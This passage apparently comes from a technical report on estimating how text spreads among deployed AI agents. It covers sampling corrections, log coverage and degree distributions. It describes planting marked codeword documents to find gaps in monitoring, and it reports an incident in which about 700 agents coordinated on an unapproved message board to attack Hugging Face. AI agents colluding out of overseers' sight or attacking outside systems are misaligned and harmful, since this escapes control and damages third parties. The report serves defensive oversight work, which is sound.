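A company can measure what its logs miss by planting known contacts between test agents. It prepares short documents with no instructions or real data, each containing its own random codeword. Some test agents write these documents as tickets, emails and files, and others open them at set times. The analyst then runs the three steps on the ordinary logs and counts how many of the planted contacts appear as arrows.

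If 40 of 50 planted contacts through tickets appear, the estimated coverage is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. Each channel needs its own estimate, because a missing document identifier affects searches and a lost trace identifier affects direct calls. The test agents should run on the same software and kinds of account as the real ones. An agent that engineers set up for a test probably has better logging than one that the sales team installed last year, so the coverage estimate is likely to be somewhat too high.

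Marked documents can also reveal unexpected readers. If a codeword turns up in the output of an agent with no record of opening the document, the logs are missing either a read or another agent that passed the text on. If an employee's account opens dozens of marked files within a minute, an agent is probably using it. Not finding a codeword is much weaker evidence, since most agents that read a document will not repeat its codeword.

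### Evidence from company deployments

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 67 responses that identified a system's main users, 52% listed employees, 40% listed outside customers, and about 8% (five systems) listed non-human users. The non-human category includes both other agents and ordinary internal software.

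The share of deployed agents that have contact with other agents could be higher or lower than 8%. A support agent that talks to customers counts as serving people, even if a billing agent reads every ticket it writes, and some of the five systems may serve only conventional software. The survey also treats each system separately, so nobody could join its answers into the graph of one company.

In the same study, 59% of the deployed systems combine more than one model, so a provider that hosts only one of them would see only part of the work. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work without a user waiting for the answer, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that runs after midnight reads text from the day before, so cutting the log at midnight would remove that contact from the graph. 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person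 intervenes. That person may stop a harmful text, which would lower the spreading rate without changing the degrees.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through events linked to Berkeley and through professional networks, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could reveal contacts that a questionnaire cannot.

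There is less evidence on how well companies log their agents. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, which Wang and colleagues cite, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% said they had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte considers audit trails of agents' full sequences of actions essential to such governance. Many companies therefore probably lack such audit trails, although the 21% figure doesn't measure logging directly.

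Even a company with good logs can miss a whole channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. No architecture diagram would have listed the board, and a company that planted marked documents only in the channels it knew about would not have put any there.

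The counts also leave the number of contacts per agent very uncertain. If each message or file had one reader, the average agent received about 58 of them, from at most 58 other agents. If every agent wrote something and read everything, each had about 1,200 contacts. If all agents had the same number of contacts, the threshold would be at least 0.017 in the first case and about 0.0008 in the second.

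## Correcting for agents and contacts that were not observed

Nearly every source described so far misses some agents or contacts, and the gaps usually make the network look safer than it is. An analyst who knows how the gaps arose can often correct for them, but the correction must match how the data were produced. *Statistical properties of sampled networks* (Lee, Kim and Jeong, 2005) compared three ways of sampling networks and found that each distorted the estimates differently.

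### Four sampling designs

In induced sampling, an analyst draws agents at random and keeps only the contacts among them. A model provider's records resemble such a sample, because they cover both ends of a contact only if both agents run on the provider's models. The resemblance holds only if customers choose a provider without regard to whom their agents contact.

In ego-centric sampling, the analyst draws agents at random and records all their contacts, including those with agents outside the sample. A company does this when it picks some of its agents and goes through their complete logs.

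In contact sampling, contacts enter the data at random, and an agent appears only if at least one of its contacts does. *Estimation of global network statistics from incomplete data* (Bliss, Danforth and Dodds, 2014) gives samples of emails and message board posts as examples. A company that stores one trace in ten has this kind of data on direct requests between its agents.

A crawl follows contacts from one agent to the next, much as the Moltbook crawlers found accounts through comments.

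For the three random designs, and for an extension of ego-centric sampling called snowball sampling, it is easy to calculate what happens to the example network of 10,000 agents at a coverage of p = 0.1:

| Design | Ordinary agents in the data | Hubs in the data | Contacts recorded per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | 10% | 10% | about one in ten |
| Ego-centric | 10% | 10% | all |
| Snowball (ego-centric, plus every agent in contact with the sample) | 41% | nearly 100% | all |
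| Contact | 34% | nearly 100% | about one in ten, but at least one |

Ego-centric data need no correction for bias, since the share of agents with each degree is right on average. A snowball sample contains too many hubs, because an agent enters it if the analyst draws either the agent itself or any of its contacts. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer (2015), in *Estimating Network Degree Distributions Under Sampling*, give the probability that an agent of degree k enters the sample as 1 − (1 − p)^(k + 1). Weighting each agent by the inverse of this probability restores the right shares. Without the weights, the threshold of the example network would be estimated at 0.023 instead of 0.040.

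### How induced sampling thins out the contacts

Suppose an agent in an induced sample has k contacts. Each contact stays in the data if the agent at the other end is also in the sample, which has probability p. The number of contacts that survive, j, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin:

Pr(j given k) = C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

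Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j contacts out of k. Stumpf and Wiuf, in *Sampling properties of random graphs*, obtain the observed degree distribution by multiplying this probability by the share of agents with true degree k and summing over all k. Statisticians call the process binomial thinning.

At p = 0.1, an ordinary agent in the example network has none of its four contacts observed 66% of the time and exactly one observed 29% of the time. A hub has about ten of its 104 contacts observed. A sample of 1,000 agents would thus contain about 650 that seem to have no contacts, and about ten hubs that seem to have about ten contacts each.

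Hubs in a real network lose observed connections in the same way. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* describes a network in which the best-connected protein has 283 partners. In random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the proteins, it has about 226, 170, 113 and 57 observed partners.

### Why reversing the thinning magnifies noise

The thinning probabilities depend only on p, so an analyst who knows p can write them in a matrix with a row for each observed degree and a column for each true degree. Multiplying this matrix by the true degree distribution gives the observed one, apart from chance variation. Inverting the matrix and multiplying the observed distribution by the inverse seems a natural way to estimate the true one.

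A small case shows why this goes wrong. Suppose p = 0.1 and no agent has more than two contacts. An agent with two contacts keeps both 1 time in 100, so each agent seen with two contacts stands for 100 real ones. Those 100 should also have produced about 18 agents seen with one contact, so the inversion removes 180 agents of degree 1 from the estimate. It then adds 81 agents of degree 0, so the total rises by only one. A single agent seen with two contacts by luck therefore changes the estimated degree counts by hundreds of agents.

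The problem is far worse at higher degrees. Bliss and colleagues derive a formula for the inverse, and under it one agent seen with ten contacts, like a typical hub in the sample above, changes some of the estimated counts by more than a trillion, with the changes alternating between positive and negative. Bliss and colleagues warn that the formula can return negative shares of agents and has limited practical use.

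Zhang and colleagues measure the problem by the matrix's condition number, which indicates how much inverting the matrix can magnify noise. They put this number at 1/p^M, where M is the largest degree. For the example network at p = 0.1, it is 10^104.

Their solution is to look for a plausible degree distribution that would produce roughly the observed data. The estimated number of agents with each degree can't be negative, and the numbers must add up to the size of the network. Among the distributions that meet these conditions, the method picks the one that best balances fit and smoothness. A distribution fits well if, after thinning, it comes close to the observed counts, with more leeway where the counts are noisy. To keep the distribution smooth, the method penalizes sharp bends in the curve from one degree to the next.

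A penalty with too little weight lets the wild swings return, and one with too much flattens real features. Zhang and colleagues set the weight by adding small random disturbances to the observed counts and checking how much the fit changes, which lets them estimate the error without knowing the true distribution.

The method was tested on nine groups of communities from the social networks Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal, with between 3,757 and 31,018 users each. For each group, the test used 20 samples of 30% of the users and compared the cumulative degree distributions (the share of users with at most a given degree). The median of the largest gap between the true and observed distributions was 0.27 to 0.48, depending on the group, and 0.01 to 0.06 with the correction. In simulated networks, the method still worked fairly well at a sampling rate of 10%.

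These results are impressive, but the test is a poor guide to the epidemic threshold. Eden, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Provable and Practical Approximations for the Degree Distribution using Sublinear Graph Samples*, point out that measures of this kind tend to ignore the highest-degree agents because there are so few of them. An estimate that left out all 100 hubs of the example network would have a largest gap of only 0.01, as good as the best result of Zhang and colleagues, but would put the threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.040. But Zhang and colleagues also calculated bounds on the threshold from their corrected distributions, and these were close to the true bounds in the social networks.

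Eden and colleagues ran the method, along with several older ones, on samples of 1% of the nodes in larger networks. All of them made large errors over most of the degree distribution, and on an Orkut network of 3 million users the method of Zhang and colleagues didn't finish in a reasonable time. The method Eden and colleagues developed needed at most 1% of the nodes to get accurate results at every degree, but its main version requires the true degree of any node it draws. A company with complete logs could therefore use it, but not a provider that sees only its own side of the network.

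The smoothness penalty may also suit agents less well than people. If a company runs thousands of copies of one deployment, each with exactly four contacts, the true degree distribution has a spike at four, and the penalty would spread that spike over neighbouring degrees.

### A correction that needs only two averages

The threshold depends only on the mean and second moment of the degree distribution, and an analyst can correct both without reconstructing the whole distribution. Each contact is observed with probability p, so dividing the observed mean degree by p gives the true one.

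For the second moment, count pairs of contacts. An agent with k contacts has k(k − 1) ordered pairs of them, and a pair survives only if both contacts do, which has probability p². The observed average of k(k − 1) is therefore p² times the true average. Stumpf and Wiuf show that this holds for any network in which these averages exist, whatever the shape of its degree distribution. Since k² is k(k − 1) plus k, the corrections are

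true mean = observed mean / p

true second moment = observed mean of k(k − 1) / p² + observed mean / p

For the example network at p = 0.1, the expected values are:

| | True | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean of k(k − 1) | 119 | 1.19 | 119 |
| Second moment | 124 | 1.69 | 124 |
| Threshold | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.040 |

Dividing each agent's observed degree by p and squaring the result gives an inflated second moment of 169 and a threshold of 0.030. The scaled-up degree is right on average, as Ganguly and Kolaczyk (2017) note in *Estimation of Vertex Degrees in a Sampled Network*, but it is noisy. At p = 0.1, the estimate for a hub with 104 contacts has a standard deviation of about 31. Squaring the estimates adds this noise to the second moment, so the network appears more connected than it is.

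If R is the observed mean of k(k − 1) divided by the observed mean degree, the corrected threshold is

λc = 1 / (1 + R/p)

Both averages in R have the same number of agents in the denominator, so that number cancels. The formula can therefore also be used for contact sampling, where agents with no surviving contacts are missing and their number is unknown. When three providers each host a third of the agents, a single provider estimates a threshold of 0.11, and setting p to 1/3 in the formula brings the estimate back to 0.040.

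For one-way contacts, the analyst needs the average of in-degree times out-degree. The same argument about pairs applies, except that when two agents read each other's text, the incoming and outgoing contacts are both observed in an induced sample with probability p, not p². The analyst should count these mutual contacts separately, divide their average number per agent by p, and divide the rest of the average product by p².

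The correction assumes that every observed contact is real, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ganguly and Kolaczyk account for false contacts in their methods. At p = 0.1, each pair of contacts at an agent counts as 100 pairs, whether or not text passed through them. Fake payments and matches on common text therefore need to be removed from the data before the correction, which would otherwise scale them up.

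### When the sample has few hubs

The corrected second moment is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. In a sample of 1,000 agents from the example network, about ten hubs account for 90% of the observed total of k(k − 1). About 97 in 100 such samples contain between 4 and 16 hubs. If contacts form at random, the corrected threshold is about 0.08 for a sample with 4 hubs and about 0.027 for a sample with 16.

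At p = 0.01 the sample has 100 agents, and 37% of such samples contain no hub. In most of those samples, no agent has more than one observed contact, so R is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 1, provided the sample contains any contacts. Resampling the same data to get an error range would not help, because the data include no hubs.

A larger sample helps, but the analyst often already knows some of the hubs, such as an orchestrator that hands out work to hundreds of other agents. In that case, it is better to include every known hub and draw only the remaining agents at random. Contacts with known hubs are then more likely to appear in the sample than other contacts, so they need a smaller weight.

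### Samples that change the shape of the distribution

Many researchers want to know whether a degree distribution follows a power law, in which the share of agents with degree k is proportional to k^(−γ) for some constant γ. Stumpf, Wiuf and May (2005), in *Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free*, showed that one can extrapolate from the degree distribution of a random sample to that of the whole network only if both belong to the same family. They do in classical random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, but a random sample of a power-law network does not follow a power law.

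The reason is that thinning affects low and high degrees differently. With an exponent of 3, agents with one contact are 8 times as common as agents with two. Under binomial thinning, they appear 16 times as common in a 20% sample, because many agents that seem to have one contact have several others that the sample missed. Estimating the exponent from these two points would give 4 instead of 3. At high degrees the curve keeps its original slope, as Stumpf and Wiuf also show.

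Some biologists disagree about how much this matters. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* reports that random samples of power-law networks closely resemble the originals. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether the power law has to fit the low degrees as well. High degrees matter more for agents, so anyone fitting a power law to corrected degrees should mainly check the fit there.

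Link-following can even make a network with no hubs appear to have a heavy tail. Researchers used to map the internet with traceroute, a program that records the machines a message passes through. They usually sent messages from one or a few computers to very many others, and the degrees in the resulting maps seemed to follow a power law. If messages take the shortest route, a map made from one computer contains little more than the link through which a message first reached each machine. In *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues calculated the degrees such a map would show for a wide range of networks.

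If every machine has the same number of links, their formula gives a distribution that resembles a power law, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the number of links grows. For a network in which every agent has five contacts, it works out as follows:

| Contacts in the map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents | 53% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 8% |

The map keeps most contacts of agents near the starting point, because the crawl has not yet reached the agents at the other end of those contacts. It omits most contacts of agents far from the starting point. The measured distribution is more uneven than the real one, but the threshold calculated from it is too high (0.35 instead of 0.2) because the map omits so many contacts.

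Achlioptas and colleagues do not know whether one can recover the true degree distribution from such a map. More starting points help, and *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) notes that some researchers think a large enough set removes the problem, at least for telling heavy-tailed networks from networks whose nodes have similar degrees. But Achlioptas and colleagues cite experiments on power-law networks in which the number of starting points needed grew in proportion to the mean degree.

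A crawler of an agent platform makes the same mistake if it stores only the contact through which it found each agent. Fetching all the contacts of each agent it visits avoids this, but a crawler that stops before covering the network will still have visited too many hubs. One remedy is to move at random from each agent to one of its contacts. According to Zhang and colleagues, a long enough walk of this kind picks contacts with equal probability, so the analyst can treat the result as contact sampling.

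### When coverage varies or is unknown

All of these corrections depend on an accurate value of p. When hubs dominate, an error in p causes a nearly proportional error in the threshold. In the example network, an analyst who assumes the coverage is 0.2 when it is 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.078. Bliss and colleagues call their assumption of known coverage critical and acknowledge that it may not hold in practice.

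Coverage can also depend on degree. Coolen and Annibale (2012), in *sampling of biological networks*, give a general model with separate probabilities of detecting a node, detecting a link and reporting a link that doesn't exist, each of which can vary with the degrees involved. Ignoring this dependence can cause large errors even in simple cases. Suppose an induced sample contains 10% of the ordinary agents in the example network but 50% of the hubs. It covers 10.4% of all agents, and correcting with p = 0.104 gives a threshold of about 0.009, less than a quarter of the true value.

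The error goes the other way if the data miss a larger share of hubs' contacts than of other contacts, as happened in some Moltbook crawls because of limits on comments per post. If the data include 2% of contacts with hubs and 10% of all others, overall coverage is 7%. Correcting with that figure gives a threshold of 0.16, four times the true value.

Coverage may also depend on how often two agents are in contact. If a log keeps a random 10% of messages, a pair that exchanged one message has a 10% chance of appearing as a contact, while a pair that exchanged 20 has an 88% chance. Bliss and colleagues had this problem with replies on Twitter, where they received between 20% and 55% of all messages in a given week. They scaled up the number of messages on each observed link, then used the scaled number to estimate how likely the link was to appear.

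### Estimating coverage from two datasets

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two datasets drawn from the same set of contacts. Suppose one log of the example network, log A, contains 5,000 contacts, log B contains 2,500, and 500 appear in both. Log A contains 500 of the 2,500 contacts in log B, so it covers about 20% of all contacts. The estimated total is therefore 5,000 / 0.2 = 25,000 contacts. This matches the true total, because the degrees in the network add up to 50,000 and each contact counts towards two of them.

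Both logs must cover the same period and use the same rule for what counts as a contact, and the analyst must recognize a contact that appears in both. If the analyst misses a fifth of the matches because account names differ between the logs, the overlap falls to 400. The coverage of log A then seems to be 16%, and the corrected threshold drops from 0.040 to 0.033.

The method also assumes that the logs are independent, so that a contact in log B is no more likely than any other to be in log A. Two crawls of Moltbook through the same API would not be independent, because the same limits on comments apply to both. Suppose that half of all contacts in the example network go through a channel that neither log records, and that log A has 40% of the others and log B 20%. The logs still have 5,000 and 2,500 contacts, but they now share 1,000. Log A then appears to cover 40% of all contacts, the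 estimated total is 12,500, half the true number, and the estimated threshold is 0.078.

An analyst cannot tell from two datasets alone whether they are independent, but a third can help. Suppose a third source covers every channel, and a random sample of 1,000 of its contacts includes 200 that are in log A and 100 that are in log B. If the logs were independent, about 20 contacts would be in both, give or take 4. With the hidden channel there would be about 40, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The third source also directly gives the correct coverage of log A, 200 out of 1,000.

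To find out whether coverage depends on degree, the analyst can calculate the overlap separately for contacts with hubs and all other contacts. If log A has 2% of the contacts with hubs and 10% of the rest, each recorded contact with a hub counts as 50 contacts and each of the others as 10. A pair of contacts at one agent then counts as the product of their two weights. The estimates are again right on average, but noisier, because a few contacts have very large weights.

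Eden and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single node whose degree they can't look up. They draw its contacts at random, one at a time, and watch for repeats. Twenty draws make 190 pairs. If an agent has 104 contacts, about 2 of these pairs will name the same contact, and if it has 4, about 48 will. Dividing 190 by the number of matching pairs gives an estimate of the degree. The draws have to be from a list of contacts, because drawing messages would return the busiest contacts more often and make the degree look too low.

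Another approach does not use coverage. Jiang, Gao and Magdon-Ismail (2020), in *Inferring Degrees from Incomplete Networks and Nonlinear Dynamics*, infer degrees from the state of each node, such as how likely it is to be infected, once a spreading process has settled. This requires knowing the equations of that process, which nobody has established for text that passes between agents.

The third source may also miss the hidden channel. Its 1,000 contacts would then all come from the visible half, with about 400 in log A, 200 in log B and 80 in both. An overlap of 80 is what we would expect if the logs were independent, so they would pass the test even though the threshold would still be wrong by a factor of almost two. Marked documents would not reveal the channel either, unless somebody already knew of it and planted some there.

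## Estimating contacts per agent when only totals are known

The corrections for incomplete data use at least partial records of individual agents' contacts. But the analyst often has only totals, such as installs per tool, messages per channel or users per product, and no record of which agent did what.

Suppose 100 agents can choose from four tools, and each tool has 50 installs. In one population, half the agents have tools A and B and the other half have C and D. Every agent has two tools, so the second moment of tools per agent is 4. In another population, 50 agents have all four tools and the other 50 have none. The average is still two, but the second moment is 50 × 16 / 100 = 8. Both populations have the same four totals, so no method can distinguish them using only the totals.

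The difference matters if agents can pass text to one another through the tools. The 2014 review of epidemic models gives the threshold for a two-sided graph as the product of two ratios, one for each side, of the mean degree to the second moment of the degree. The ratio for the tools can be calculated from the installs, but the ratio for the agents could be 2/4 or 2/8, so the threshold for the second population is half that for the first.

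What the totals leave out is overlap. An agent with three tools has nine ordered pairs of tools, counting each tool paired with itself, so squaring an agent's number of tools is the same as counting its pairs. The second moment is therefore

(sum over all ordered pairs of tools of the number of agents that have both) / (number of agents)

The installs of tool A show how many agents have A, but between 0 and 50 of them could also have B.

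### Choosing the least committed network

Bank regulators have had this problem for decades. A balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent to other banks in total and how much it has borrowed from them, but usually not which banks were involved. With 100 banks, there are 200 totals and 9,900 possible pairs of lender and borrower.

Maximum-entropy reconstruction assigns a probability to every network that could exist among the banks. Many assignments match the known totals on average, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy,

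S = −Σ P(G) ln P(G)

where the sum runs over all candidate networks G and P(G) is the probability of each. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread as evenly as the totals allow, so the result includes as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals. Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstruction methods for networks*, review this approach. If the analyst knows the number of links each node sends and receives, the probability of a link from i to j is

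p_ij = x_i y_j / (1 + x_i y_j)

Here x_i measures how readily node i sends links, and y_j measures how readily node j receives them. The analyst solves for these values so that each node's expected number of links matches its known number.

For tools, each agent has an x and each tool has a y. If the analyst knows only the number of installs of each tool, nothing distinguishes one agent from another, so they all get the same x. The probability that an agent has a tool is then the tool's installs divided by the number of agents. In the example with four tools, each agent has each tool independently with probability 0.5. The second moment is 5, close to the bottom of the possible range.

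The estimate is so low because the method treats installs of different tools as independent. Suppose 10,000 agents can choose from 100 tools with 500 installs each, so the average agent has five. Maximum entropy expects any two tools to share 25 agents and puts the second moment at about 30. If the same 500 agents installed every tool, any two tools would share 500 agents and the second moment would be 500. Squartini and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, treating nodes as alike avoids arbitrary assumptions but makes the reconstruction less accurate for networks whose nodes differ greatly.

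Nobody has published how much the users of different MCP servers overlap, and npm's counts can't show it. But some heavy users probably adopt many tools at once. A developer who connects an agent to a code host, a database and a browser adds one install to each tool's total.

### What happened with banks

The earliest version of the method estimated the sizes of loans. Its purpose was to infer direct exposures between financial institutions (*Reconstructing networks* (2020)). It sets the loan from bank i to bank j at the total that i lent, times the total that j borrowed, divided by the sum of all loans. It therefore assigns a loan to every pair in which one bank lends anything and the other borrows anything.

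Real lending networks usually have far fewer links. *The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017) tested seven reconstruction methods on 25 financial networks from 13 jurisdictions. The networks were confidential, so researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own data and shared only the scores. The Italian interbank network had about 535 banks, and the average bank lent to about six others.

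Maximum entropy reproduced loan sizes well, but a method that uses as few links as possible was usually best at reproducing which links existed. Maximum entropy also came a close second at ranking banks by how much damage their failure would do, which Anand and colleagues take as a sign that this kind of contagion depends more on loan sizes than on the pattern of links.

That is less reassuring for agents, because text doesn't spread like financial losses. A bank that spreads its loans over many borrowers loses little when one of them fails, which is why *Reconstruction of financial network for robust estimation of systemic risk* (2011) warns that maximum entropy understates contagion. An agent that writes to many readers can pass the whole text to each of them. If an analyst applied the method to message totals and counted every nonzero entry as a contact, each of the 10,000 agents in the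 example network would appear to be in contact with all the others. The estimated threshold would be 0.0001 instead of 0.040, so the method would greatly overstate the agents' vulnerability rather than understate it as it does for banks.

Later methods also use the number of links. Squartini and colleagues describe one in which the probability of a link depends on the two nodes' totals, s_i and s_j:

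p_ij = z s_i s_j / (1 + z s_i s_j)

The analyst chooses the constant z so that the expected number of links matches the actual number. If that number is unavailable, the links among a subset of nodes are enough, but Squartini and colleagues warn that the subset must be random. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, a method of this type clearly performed best among those that generate many possible networks.

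Suppose the analyst knows that the example network has 25,000 contacts and also knows how many messages each agent handles. If the hubs handle 26 times as many messages as the ordinary agents, matching the ratio of their contacts (104 to 4), the formula gives a threshold of about 0.041, which is almost exactly right. If all agents handle the same number of messages, the formula gives every pair the same probability, so the estimated second moment falls to about 30 and the estimated threshold rises to 0.17.

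The first result depends entirely on the assumption that an agent's message volume is proportional to its number of contacts. If 100 coding agents sent most of the messages, but each wrote to only one partner, the formula would wrongly estimate that they were hubs. The corresponding assumption for banks has held up in many data sets, but nobody has tested it for agents.

The closest financial parallel to agents and tools is a network of investors and the assets they hold. *Enhanced capital-asset pricing model for the reconstruction of bipartite financial networks* (2016) reports that standard maximum-entropy methods also make these networks too dense, and adapts the formula with z to them. For agents and tools, s_i would be an agent's total activity and s_j the tool's installs. An analyst with only install counts has no s_i, so the formula again can't distinguish between agents.

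### Asking for counts by group

Survey researchers can learn about a network without asking anyone to name a contact, by asking a sample of people how many of their contacts belong to each of several groups. They call the answers aggregated relational data. One example question, from *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017), is how many households in the respondent's network have had an adult with typhoid, malaria or cholera in the past six months.

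The simplest way to turn such answers into a degree is to scale them up. If an agent has three contacts in groups that make up 15% of all agents, its estimated degree is 3 / 0.15 = 20. The equivalent questions for agents might be:

- To an operator: "Last week, how many different agents in each of these departments wrote text that your agent read?"
- To the same operator: "How many different agents in each department read text that your agent wrote?"
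- To a log: for each reader, count the distinct accounts whose documents it opened, grouped by the writer's department.

The first two questions go to the same operator because the one-way threshold depends on each agent's in-degree and out-degree jointly. All three questions are about the number of distinct agents, because a message count would make two agents that exchange many messages look like hubs.

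If every possible contact belongs to exactly one group, the answers add up to the agent's degree, as Tseng (2026) points out in *Activity-Conditioned Residual Association from Aggregated Relational Data*. So if the third question can be answered from a log for every department, with "outside the company" as an extra group, the log gives exact degrees for the contacts it records. Grouping is more useful when an operator has to answer from memory or when the log identifies the writers in only some departments.

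The choice of groups can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the only group in the question is the 100 hubs of the example network, perhaps because they are well-known orchestrators. They are 1% of the agents but have about a fifth of the contacts. If contacts form at random, an ordinary agent with four contacts has on average 0.83 with hubs. Dividing by the hubs' 1% share of agents gives an estimated degree of 83 instead of 4.

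It is safer to group agents by something unrelated to how connected they are, such as the last digit of an account number, if the numbers were assigned at random. Asking only about contacts whose numbers end in a given digit then records each contact with a probability of 0.1, as in a 10% random sample, so the correction based on pairs of contacts recovers the second moment.

For groups that are not random, Breza and colleagues fit a model using answers from a sample and basic characteristics, including group membership, for everyone. The model gives each node its own tendency to form links and a position in an abstract space, where nearby nodes are more likely to be linked. They use the answers to estimate roughly where each group and respondent lies, and assign values to nodes outside the sample from respondents with similar characteristics. They then generate many networks from the fitted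 model and average the statistic they want across them. *Consistently estimating graph statistics using Aggregated Relational Data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) proves that such answers contain enough information to estimate the parameters of a common model of this type.

They tested the method on 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, where earlier research had mapped the links among nearly 16,500 households. They used these maps to work out the answers that about 30% of the households would have given. For these households, the estimated degrees correlated strongly with the true ones. The method was much less reliable at finding the best-connected households. Of the sampled households it placed in the top tenth by centrality (a measure that also counts how well connected a household's contacts are), 47% belonged there. The share fell to 29% when households outside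 the sample were included, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random.

The results may be worse for agents. The answers in the test came from the maps, so they contained no errors of memory. The villages were also much denser than the example network. In the median village, the average household had links to about 8% of all households, while the average agent in the example network is in contact with 0.05% of the others. Breza and colleagues warn that answers may provide little information about very sparse networks, because most respondents have few contacts in any group. They also say that the method can't establish whether a particular link exists, so researchers may be able to use it to estimate how many contacts an agent has, but not to trace a text from one agent to another.

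### Narrowing the range with a concentration share

One extra number about heavy users can help even without a sample. A registry or tool provider that can tell its users apart could calculate the share of installs made by the 1% of agents with the most tools.

In the example with 10,000 agents, 100 tools and 50,000 installs, the second moment of tools per agent can be anywhere from 25, if every agent has five tools, to 500, if 500 agents have all 100 and the rest have none. If the top 1% of agents made 10% of the installs, those 100 agents would have 5,000 installs, or 50 each on average.

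For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when everyone has the same number. The lowest possible second moment therefore has 50 tools for each of the top 100 agents and four or five for each of the others, which gives 45.7. In general, if the mean is m and the top 1% have a share s, the second moment is at least

100 s² m² + (1 − s)² m² / 0.99

The value is highest when the installs are as unequal as possible, but no agent outside the top 1% can have more tools than the least equipped agent inside it, which has at most 50. The extreme case is 1,000 agents with 50 tools each and 9,000 with none, which gives 1,000 × 2,500 / 10,000 = 250. Giving some of the top agents all 100 tools would raise their squares, but it would leave fewer tools for the least equipped of them. That would lower the limit for everyone else and reduce the sum of squares by more than the top agents added.

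A second share narrows the range further. Suppose the top 10% made 40% of the installs:

| What the analyst knows | Lowest second moment | Highest second moment | Mean / second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs per tool | 25 | 500 | 0.010 to 0.20 |
| Also that the top 1% made 10% | 46 | 250 | 0.020 to 0.11 |
| Also that the top 10% made 40% | 60 | 114 | 0.044 to 0.083 |

The two shares narrow the range from a factor of 20 to a factor of about two. The first share alone rules out the maximum-entropy estimate of 30, which implies that the top 1% made only about 2% of installs. Adding that share as a constraint raises the estimate to 50, which is possible but still near the bottom of the range, because the method spreads installs as evenly as it can within each group.

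The same reasoning works for contacts, but the upper limit on the second moment is much weaker. In the example network, the top 1% of agents have 20.8% of the contacts. The formula gives a second moment of at least 124, which is the true value because all the hubs have the same degree. The analyst can therefore conclude that the threshold is at most 0.040 without seeing any individual agent's contacts. But an agent can have up to 9,999 contacts, and the top 1% would have the same share if one hub had nearly all of the hubs' contacts and the other 99 had about four each. The second moment would then be about 10,000 and the threshold 0.0005. Knowing that the largest degree is 104 would rule this out and put the threshold between 0.010 and 0.040.

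The share must be calculated from agents alone. If the top 1% includes build servers that install every tool each night, the share is too high, and even a small error matters because the bound depends on the square of the share. In the example with 100 tools, if such machines raise the share from 10% to 15%, the lower bound rises from 46 to 75, and the analyst would wrongly rule out a population whose true second moment is 60.

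## Judging how heavy the tail of the distribution is

The largest hubs have the most influence on the epidemic threshold, and a sample often contains few of them or none. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the highest degrees they observed and extend it to higher ones. They usually fit a power law, k^(−α), in which a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Agents with degree 100 are a hundredth as common as agents with degree 10 if α is 2, and a thousandth as common if α is 3.

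### Fitting the curve

A power law appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so many researchers used to draw a line through the plotted shares and estimate the exponent from its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tried this in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* on 10,000 simulated whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and got an estimate of 1.5. The method they proposed has since become standard.

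Few distributions follow a power law at low degrees, so the analyst sets a lower cut-off, k_min, and ignores all agents below it. For the remaining n agents, the exponent is approximately

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(k_i / (k_min − 1/2))

where the sum runs over the agents' degrees k_i. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent that makes the observed degrees most probable. The approximation is good to about 1% if the cut-off is at least 6. For lower cut-offs, a computer has to solve the exact equation. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n.

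To choose the cut-off, the analyst repeats the fit for every candidate and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap, at any degree, between the share of agents up to that degree in the data and the share the fitted curve predicts. A cut-off that is too low biases the exponent, while one that is too high discards usable data. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the method worked well when about 1,000 or more values lay above the cut-off.

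The formula returns an exponent for any data, whether or not they follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) explains that the geometric mean is the only feature of the data that affects the estimate. For the example network of 10,000 agents, with the cut-off at 4, the most likely exponent is about 9.7. A network following that power law would have practically no agents with 104 contacts, and its threshold would be 0.24 instead of 0.040.

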